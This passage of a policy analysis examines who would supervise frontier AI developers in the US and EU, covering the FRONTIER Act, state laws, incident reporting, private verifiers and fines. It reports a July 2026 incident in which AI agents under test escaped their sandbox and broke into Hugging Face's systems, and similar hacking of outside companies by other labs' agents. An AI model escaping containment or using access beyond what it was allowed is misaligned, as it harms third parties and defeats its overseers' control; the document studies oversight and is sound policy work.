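When Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act in July, they moved the job from CAISI to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules for developers' safety plans, license IVOs and receive incident reports. As in the June draft, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in would bring penalty cases. The Commerce Secretary would hold the bill's emergency powers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

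The bill specifies the rules much more carefully than it specifies who would write them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary position and lets the Commerce Secretary fill it, whereas the department's other under secretaries need the President's nomination and the Senate's approval. The July bill authorised no money and no special hiring, and allowed only limited fees. It also did not mention CAISI, which employs the federal government's civilian experts on testing frontier models.

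The post argues that a new office would struggle to meet the bill's deadlines. It would have 180 days to produce its main regulations, and would first have to find an under secretary, hire staff and consult experts. This criticism seems right, because the office would have to publish its proposals within a few months of opening to leave time for public comment. CAISI could start with people who know the developers, but the post argues that it is also unlikely to work well soon, now that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano have left.

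Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create an office led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. This addresses part of the criticism, since senators could question nominees about AI before they began to regulate it. But confirmation takes time, which makes short deadlines for the first rules harder to meet.

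Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. In the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise "strong government oversight", civil penalties and a targeted emergency power, but do not name an agency to exercise them. By early December, three bills proposed a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. Congress had more or less stopped arguing about which department to use, but had not passed any of the three bills.

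### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the same date as on Obernolte and Trahan's draft. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' national security risks and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment.

The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the lead in evaluating those risks. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks and can use classified information that a civilian tester may never see. But it is a spy agency that rarely explains itself, so developers and the public would find it hard to check its conclusions. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that finds security flaws.

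Other parts of the government kept some of the work. CAISI continued to test models under agreements with developers, and Commerce's export-control office restricted two of Anthropic's models ten days after the order. The White House also has a Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which two senators asked Clayton and the White House's science adviser for a more comprehensive approach. The request made sense, because a developer with a worrying test result could reasonably have called any of four offices.

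A President can divide work among existing agencies much faster than Congress can create a new one. But an executive order can't give an agency power over companies without a basis in statute, and it can end as abruptly as Biden's reporting requirement did. The 2026 order therefore created a set of testers, and the government still lacks the kind of supervisor proposed in 2023.

### New offices in old departments

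The table compares the main designs. The SB 1047 row describes the version that Newsom vetoed.

| Law or bill | Body | Who chooses its head | Can it make rules? | Who enforces | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | New board in the Government Operations Agency | Governor picks five of nine members, legislative leaders four | The agency could, with the board's approval | State attorney general | No separate division after August 2024 |
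| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Existing emergency-services office | Governor, with state senate's consent | Very few | State attorney general | No new office |
| RAISE Act (New York, amended 2026) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Governor picks the department's head, with state senate's consent | Yes | State attorney general | Charges large developers |
| EU AI Act (2024) | New AI Office in the European Commission | Commission | The Commission can | Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work |
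| Senate bill (December 2024) | New office in Commerce | President, with Senate's consent | Yes | Under secretary and US Attorney General | $50 million; up to 50 special hires |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | CAISI, in Commerce | Commerce Secretary | A few, such as fees and standards for IVOs | US and opted-in state attorneys general | $100 million a year for three years; fees |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New under secretary in Commerce | Commerce Secretary; in the November revision, the Senate confirms an assistant secretary | Yes, within narrow limits | US and opted-in state attorneys general | July bill authorised no money; limited fees |

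None of the seven laws and bills creates a separate agency. Five add a new body to an existing department, and two, SB 53 and the June draft, extend an existing office. SB 1047 originally proposed a larger new body than its final version did, whereas the FRONTIER Act replaced CAISI with a new office.

An office inside a department can use the department's lawyers, buildings and payroll staff, which saves money and perhaps a year of preparation. Politicians can also support it without defending a new agency. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* made commissioners easier to dismiss, Congress gives up less of the supervisor's independence by choosing a department over a commission.

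A bigger problem is that Commerce exists largely to help American business. Under the June draft, CAISI would "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI and also license the bodies that would check on developers. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics persuaded Congress that it could not do both jobs properly, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave the licensing to the NRC. A supervisor in Commerce could face the same conflict, especially if its head owed the job to a Secretary who wanted American models to sell well abroad.

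In most of these designs, the supervisor also has to ask someone else to go to court. This protects developers from an office that both investigates and prosecutes. But attorneys general have many other cases, and an attorney general with no AI specialists may not want to spend years fighting a rich company over whether a biological test was adequate. Only the Commission and the 2024 Senate bill's under secretary could impose fines themselves.

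### Whether the states keep their supervisors

Every federal bill also has to specify what happens to the state laws. Whether federal law preempts, or displaces, them largely determines who supervises frontier AI, since only states have passed laws that create even a modest supervisor.

The first big attempt to block state AI regulation was a ten-year moratorium on most of it, which the House passed in 2025 as part of a budget bill. The moratorium came with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A President can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges.

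Obernolte and Trahan's June draft offered a federal supervisor in exchange for preempting state laws. The preemption would have covered many state laws and lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and DLA Piper thought the wording could reach all three state frontier laws. The part of the draft that set up CAISI would also have expired after three years. If Congress then failed to renew it, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal supervisor lost its statutory basis. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

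The July FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause that, according to Rep. Trahan's office, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could enforce the federal duties if they opted in. California's attorney general could therefore still take a developer to court, but New York's new office would have very little left to write rules about.

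There might also be a gap between state and federal supervision. Under the July bill, large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety plans, and the under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for those plans. If preemption applied from the first day, developers could spend months without a state supervisor or a working federal one. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal rules were ready.

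The SAFE AI Act would still let states regulate AI. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

The case for a single federal supervisor is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A developer trains a model once and releases it across the country, so any state that regulates the training in effect regulates it for everyone. A federal office can also use classified information about weapons, which a state financial regulator can't. But the state laws already exist, and the federal office hasn't been created yet. State supervisors would also remain in place if a President told the Commerce Department to scale back its supervision, or if Congress didn't fund it. The July version of the bill would have preempted the states without authorising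 money for a federal replacement, so the states would have given up a lot and received very little in return.

On 18 November, the day before Trahan released her revision, California's Governor Newsom published recommendations for baseline safety standards that the state would set, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not law, but if the legislature adopts them, California will need someone to write the standards, which is close to the job that Wiener's Frontier Model Division would have had.

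## How a supervisor would learn that rules are being broken

A safety regulator in Sacramento or Washington can punish only the violations it discovers. Most of the relevant activity happens on a developer's own computers, so outsiders see nothing unusual if a company skips a test or lets its staff use a model that nobody has assessed.

### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face published its account of the incident five days before OpenAI did. LawAI, a legal research organisation, counts the incident among several containment failures that companies and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed within a few weeks. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) links to later reports that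 systems from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked outside companies during tests.

No federal AI law required OpenAI to tell the government. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so it probably didn't require a report either. Officials could read what the companies and journalists published, and OpenAI may have told them more in private.

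Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who campaign for independent verification, wrote that the public knew about such failures "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". That is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. But a victim can only report an attack it notices, and if the agents had escaped their sandbox but stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

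The FRONTIER Act would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", starting when it had good reason to believe one had occurred. Unlike California's law, the bill would cover a loss of control that hurts nobody. The July text does not define "loss of control", though a sandbox escape sounds like one. The report would need to include only the date, the reason the incident was critical, and whether it involved internal use of a model, unless the Under Secretary wrote a rule requiring more.

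Agreeing on a definition of a reportable incident could take years. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who annotated OpenAI's June blueprint, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

### Ways of finding out

Incident reports are one of six main sources of information for a supervisor.

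| Source | What it reveals | What it misses | What a developer could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory request | Existing documents and test results | Anything officials don't know to ask for | Concerns that staff never wrote down |
| Site inspection | Security and daily working practices | Most of what a model can do | Experiments on rented computers elsewhere |
| Audit | Whether the company followed its procedures | Dangers the procedures ignore | Records outside the audit's scope |
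| Incident report | Failures that staff noticed | Failures that nobody noticed | A serious incident that it classes as minor |
| Register | Who the developers and their owners are | What they are building | Its real owners |
| Whistleblower | Deliberate concealment | Anything staff don't know | Work it confines to a few trusted people |

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. It would not give the Under Secretary subpoena power or a general right to demand documents, so the Under Secretary might receive a worrying incident report and be unable to get the computer logs behind it. For the largest developers, though, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by a private verifier and see the supporting material.

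The bill's register would also omit large developers' models and training runs, though it would list their offices, major owners and contacts. To count as large, a company needs more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as $1 billion in AI spending. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue would still have to report incidents, but it could stay off the register and avoid the annual audit.

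Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Under the bill, these summaries would be the main regular source of information about unreleased models.

Because the 72 hours start when a developer learns of an incident, a company that monitors its models badly will have less to report. In aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days, through a scheme run by NASA, can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. An AI supervisor could partly remedy this problem by offering similar leniency for prompt reports of near misses. It would still hear little about models with published weights because, as Khan notes, their developers can't see what happens to them.

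Employees are often the only people who can expose a deliberate cover-up. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would have protected AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill left that section out. An employee could still send the Under Secretary a confidential report, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it. SB 53 protects some employees in California, mainly those whose work involves managing severe risks.

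### Enforcing rules and supervising companies

An official who enforces a fixed rule checks whether a company did a particular thing, such as publishing its safety framework on time. The company knows in advance what it has to do, and a court can easily review the official's decision.

In his 2025 argument for supervising frontier developers, Peter Wills of GovAI explains that bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at every level and examine new products before launch, without first suspecting a violation. They then use their judgment to decide whether to offer informal advice, ask for changes or begin a formal case. A bank has good reason to take the advice because it will keep dealing with the same officials.

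Wills proposes a law that would bar companies from training models above a computing threshold unless they accept supervision. At first, supervisors would read regular reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also monitor what developers do with unreleased models. A supervisor with that access might have asked OpenAI about its sandbox before the agents escaped from it.

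The main objection is that so much discretion lets officials act arbitrarily and can leave companies unsure how to comply. Informal pressure is especially hard to challenge because it often produces no order that a company can appeal. In 2025 US bank regulators stopped examining banks for "reputation risk" after complaints that examiners had used it to push banks into dropping lawful customers.

Supervisors can also be too gentle. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had the access they needed and had found many of the problems, but they did not make the bank fix them in time.

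GovAI replies that good design and good hiring can keep these problems under control. It recommends limiting supervision to the most capable systems and the most serious risks, and protecting the information that supervisors collect. One reason it gives for preferring supervision to fixed rules is that AI changes quickly. That is a strong argument for letting officials look around and ask questions, since an unnecessary question does a developer little harm, but a weaker one for letting them delay releases at their discretion, because an unjustified delay could make a company lose its lead. A statute could give supervisors broad access but require written reasons for any instruction that delays a model's release.

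### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of this judgment to IVOs, the private verifiers that the Under Secretary would license. Each very large developer would have to hire one. To get a licence, an IVO would propose its own tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would then have the difficult job of assessing whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

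An IVO could see unredacted documents and records, talk to staff and examine systems, including those for internal use. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough.

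If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. It could report other violations to the federal or state attorneys general, but would not have to. The 72 hours would start only when the IVO reached its conclusion, so a hesitant IVO could take weeks to decide without missing the deadline.

The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. A careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected. An IVO that had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix could keep its licence if the developer had ignored the advice.

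Companies in the bill's lower "large" category would need only an annual compliance audit, which checks whether a developer keeps the promises in its own safety framework. A developer that promised little could pass easily. Illinois will require compliance audits from January 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

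Outside assessors currently see much less than an IVO would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is the founding framework of an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. It finds that even the best assessments of AI companies lack the extensive non-public information that auditors use in older industries. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

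IVO assessments might also start late. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity received its licence, so if nobody qualified, they would have no duty to hire one. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. Because it would review the whole market, it might not notice that one IVO had been too lenient with one developer.

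### Who picks the verifier

The July bill would let developers choose their own IVOs. Only about five companies would need one, so an IVO that upset a client could lose a fifth of its market. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's plan because developers would hire their own auditors and there would be no government-licensed evaluators. Fathom, which Freedman runs, promotes IVOs. Licensing would keep out verifiers with obvious ties to the industry, but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed verifier.

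In November 2026, Representative Trahan proposed that the government assign verifiers to developers. Congress considered a similar idea for credit-rating agencies after their generous ratings of mortgage securities contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

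An experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. The researchers assigned pollution auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors hired by the factories themselves. The factories they inspected also cut their pollution.

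The experiment changed how auditors were paid and checked as well as who chose them, so assigning auditors without the other changes might achieve less. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging the risk from an AI model. And if the Commerce Secretary controlled the assignments, a politically favoured developer might get a friendly verifier. Random assignment would prevent that, provided there were enough qualified IVOs.

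Other proposals would change the verifier's incentives. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. Insurers would have a strong reason to look carefully at ordinary losses, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that cost more than they could pay.

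### Testing by the government

The government could avoid the problem of hired verifiers by testing the models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI already does this under voluntary agreements that cover models before and after release. Khan argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to handle. There are about five frontier developers, so government testing might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

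An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, replies that CAISI can't run the tests because they don't exist yet. That is a reason to have many organisations inventing tests, which the government could pay for with grants, but it doesn't explain why private companies should also decide whether a developer has passed. The Massachusetts senate voted in July to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the provision was still stuck in negotiations with the House in early December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

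Under OpenAI's plan for compulsory CAISI tests, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would then depend on CAISI's capacity and be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She thinks the cost of experts and of secure computers that can handle classified information would constrain CAISI more than computing power would, because running a finished model takes little computing power compared with training one.

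CAISI, which had at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, is poorly equipped to do that work. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described it as "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though not all of them were supervisors.

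Any supervisor will need people who have worked at frontier developers, because few others have the right experience. Some of them will want to go back, and may hesitate to anger a future employer. Conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before officials can rejoin the industry would help, but strict rules would also discourage applicants. OpenAI recommends faster hiring, but that would not reduce the difference in pay between the supervisor and the developers. GovAI hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract people who could earn more elsewhere. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Demis Hassabis proposes that the industry pay for both staff and computing power. This would narrow the pay gap but make the supervisor depend on the companies, as Google's plan would.

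CAISI's independence from politicians is also in doubt. News agencies now call it CAISSI, for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report by The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties could get a warning to the President faster, but they could also let the White House suppress an inconvenient finding. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

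## Naming violators and fining them

A supervisor that finds a violation can publish the developer's name at very little cost. Anderljung and colleagues, who took the idea from financial regulators, thought publicity could deter violations if combined with other tools.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a regulator that punishes someone for insider trading or market manipulation must publish its decision online as soon as it has told that person. The notice gives the person's name and the nature of the violation, and stays up for at least five years. If the person appeals, the regulator must also report the appeal and its result. The regulator can delay the notice or leave out the name if naming would be disproportionate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also publishes its penalties, and it announces many lawsuits when it files them, before a judge has ruled.

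American frontier AI laws name companies much less readily. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's new office will keep reports of safety incidents confidential and publish only anonymised totals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, take a similar approach. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which one an anonymous report describes. All three would also require a public list of the large developers that have registered, so people could notice a missing name.

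The compliance audits in SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act come closer to a published decision. A developer must publish a copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, including any material departures from its own safety framework. The developer would in effect have to announce its own violations, though it could redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

### Whether naming deters

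Anderljung and colleagues cited the regulators' practice but no study showing that it works. The best evidence comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000 or $45,000. Employers fined just above the cutoff are much like those fined just below it, so the economist Matthew Johnson could compare violations at workplaces near each group. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), he found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of a named employer. He estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections would.

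Johnson's evidence suggests that employers complied mainly because they feared how their workers would respond. That might carry over to AI, where a few thousand researchers have rare skills and can easily change jobs. But one more press release might make little difference to the leading AI developers, which receive criticism every week, whereas a local factory may never have been in the news before.

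The evidence from share prices is less encouraging. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial companies and others whose penalties became public in the 2000s. British regulators usually announced a case only when they imposed the penalty, so the market learned of the offence and the fine together. On average, the companies lost almost nine times as much in market value as they paid in fines. But share prices fell only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, not when it had hurt other people. In an earlier American study of 478 environmental violations by listed companies, Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that the companies' market value fell by roughly the size of the legal penalties, which left no sign of a separate loss of reputation.

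Customers and investors seem to punish a company that might cheat them, but to care much less when it harms strangers. Most victims of an engineered disease would have no dealings with the developer, so naming violators would probably work better against a developer that lied to its customers about security than against one that skipped a biological test.

Large customers could put pressure on a named developer. A bank or a government department that spends millions on a model could require in its contract that the developer have no unresolved safety violations. If the developer were named, the customer could switch to a rival, unless the rival had been named too. Stock-market listings may not add much pressure. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices might barely react to a missed AI test.

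Publicity may also lose its effect when a lot of money is at stake. Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano sent letters to about 34,000 people in three US states who were late with their taxes. Letters that drew more attention to the public lists of tax debtors made people who owed less than $2,500 more likely to pay, but had no clear effect on people who owed more. Reminders about financial penalties worked for both groups. The study looked at individuals, not companies, but a developer would lose far more by delaying a major release than by being publicly embarrassed.

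A supervisor must also decide when to name a developer. A company can lose customers or investors over an accusation that the supervisor later withdraws. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed in February 2024 to name more of the companies it was investigating, but dropped the central part of the plan in March 2025 after objections from industry and politicians. But if a supervisor waited for every appeal to end, the model might be obsolete before anyone heard about the violation. The EU's rule for financial markets is a reasonable compromise. It requires regulators to publish their decisions once they have made them and to note any appeal. A supervisor could name a developer earlier when users needed an immediate warning.

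### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where F is the fine, p is the probability that the company has to pay it, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. The idea goes back to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. If a company has a one-in-four chance of being caught, for example, the fine must be more than four times the gain.

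The table shows the largest fines that five laws and bills allow for ordinary violations.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Whom it covers | Who seeks or imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | Any frontier developer | US and opted-in state attorneys general, in court |
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | State attorney general, in court |
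| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same | Same |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Same as New York | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any provider of a general-purpose model | European Commission |

California's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), lists nearly the same violations. Illinois also penalizes failing to have an audit. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying an emergency order is ten times its ordinary penalty.

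The maximum fines in California and New York were originally ten times higher. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis written during the passage of SB 53. New York's legislature originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor then negotiated amendments that cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

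Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue releases a model without a required assessment and completes the assessment 30 days later. Assume that releasing the model a month early earns it an extra $500 million in profit, and that it has an even chance (p = 0.5) of having to pay the maximum fine. The profit and the probability are invented for this example. Assume also that the law treats the missing assessment as a single continuing violation.

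Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum fine would be $30 million (30 days at $1 million a day), which the developer takes in in about five hours. If the probability of being caught is p = 0.5, the expected fine is $15 million, far below the $500 million gain. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, it would come out $470 million ahead. To deter it at p = 0.5, the daily maximum would have to be more than $33 million.

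Under the EU's rule, the maximum fine would be 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. The expected fine of $750 million exceeds the gain, so it should deter the developer. It would not if p were below one-third, or if the early release were worth more than $750 million. California's law has no daily clause, so a single violation would cost at most $1 million, about ten minutes of the developer's revenue.

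The result depends heavily on the assumed gain, which would be much smaller if the assessment delayed the release by a few hours instead of a month. At the same rate of profit, about $17 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's $15 million expected fine would deter a developer from skipping a test that takes less than a day. The bill's fines might therefore work quite well for routine paperwork and quick tests, but they would do little to stop a developer from skipping a long investigation into whether a model could escape its control.

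The chance of paying a fine may also be lower than one-half. Someone has to discover the violation, an attorney general has to decide to sue, and a court has to agree. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is only 51%. Courts also often impose less than the maximum. The state laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

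The formula leaves out costs other than the fine, such as lawyers' bills and bad publicity. If bad publicity cost the developer another nine times the $30 million fine, as in the British study, the total would be $300 million and the expected loss $150 million, which is still less than the gain. Some managers will run the test even without the threat of a fine, because they think they should obey the law or because they worry about the same dangers as the supervisor.

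### One violation or many

When a law caps fines per violation, the total depends on how violations are counted. If a developer skips a test promised in its safety framework, then publishes a report saying that it ran the test, it commits at least two violations in California, with a combined maximum fine of $2 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, each violation could count again for every day that it continued. Skipping the test would plainly remain a violation until the developer ran it, but the developer would argue that the false statement was a violation only on the day it published the report. The bill doesn't specify whether a false statement counts again each day, which could change the maximum fine by $29 million over 30 days.

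The Future of Privacy Forum compared Congress's June draft with the state laws and noted that the state laws have no clear daily limit, so a state might pursue several violations from one day. California's courts have allowed high violation counts under other laws. In 2022 an appeal court there upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the court accepted a count of about 240,000 violations, based largely on the number of marketing materials the company had circulated. Counts under SB 53 would probably be much lower, because it punishes a company for failing to publish a document or report an incident, and a developer has far fewer documents to publish than a medical company has brochures.

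Neither New York's law nor Illinois's explains what makes a violation "subsequent". In a single lawsuit over two missed reports, an attorney general might claim $3 million for the second. The developer would reply that the higher amount applies only after a court has already punished it once.

### Fixed and proportional fines

Fixed fines are easy to understand, but they are a much heavier burden for small companies. A $30 million fine is 0.06% of the annual revenue of the developer in the example, but it would be 6% for a developer with $500 million in revenue, twice the EU's percentage. A start-up that had trained a frontier model with investors' money but had no sales yet might not survive the fine. The FRONTIER Act's penalty clause, in the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and does not require courts to consider a company's size.

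California, New York and Illinois protect small developers, perhaps more than they intended. All three states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish some information about new models, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. The attorney general could not use those clauses to fine a start-up with billions of dollars in funding and $400 million in revenue for failing to report a critical safety incident.

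Anthropic's proposal to link fines to worldwide revenue would deter large developers better than the state laws do, because the fines would scale with the company. But a percentage of revenue produces only a small fine for a company with little revenue, so the EU needs its €15 million alternative. The EU's 3% limit equals that amount at a turnover of €500 million. For large groups, the percentage may have little to do with AI. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and 3% of that would be more than $10 billion.

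California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped fines for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and fines for later violations at 30%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. Such fines would have worked even against a rich start-up without revenue. But the final version of the bill reserved them for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that skipped a test without either result would not have faced these fines.

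Congress could also let a court take away whatever the developer gained by breaking the rule and add a further penalty. This fits Becker's condition best, because the fine would rise with G. But it would be hard to prove how much a developer earned by releasing a model a month early, since nobody can observe what its customers would have done otherwise. A percentage of revenue is cruder but much easier to calculate.

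### Who collects

In the United States, attorneys general would have to go to court for nearly all of these fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who had opted in could sue, but would normally have to tell the federal government first. The US Attorney General could then join the case or bring a separate one over the same violations. A separate federal case would pause the state's case, which could resume if the federal one ended without a decision on the merits. This would protect a developer from paying twice for the same violation, but it would also let an administration friendly to the developer delay a state's lawsuit by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

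The bill would let attorneys general ask for an injunction (a court order to comply) as well as a fine. The injunction may matter more for a company that can easily afford a fine of $1 million a day, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court.

New York's new office and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency can impose one small penalty themselves. After notice and a hearing, they can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to register or leaves false information uncorrected. The developer in the example earns that in less than a second. The federal bill sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for a similar failure, but an attorney general would have to collect it. If a federal supervisor wanted to impose larger fines without going to court, the company might have a right to a jury trial.

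Illinois puts the money from its main fines into a fund that belongs to the attorney general's office. This could help pay for lawyers who understand AI, which few such offices have. It also gives the office a financial incentive to sue, though probably a weak one, since the fines are $1 million to $3 million.

### The first cases

No company had paid a fine under any of these laws by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. The FRONTIER Act had not passed, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

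California's law has been in force since January 2026, but the state's attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Disputes like this one, over the meaning of a document the developer wrote, will be common under a law that fines developers for breaking their own promises.

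The European Commission has gone furthest. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents that summer in which AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

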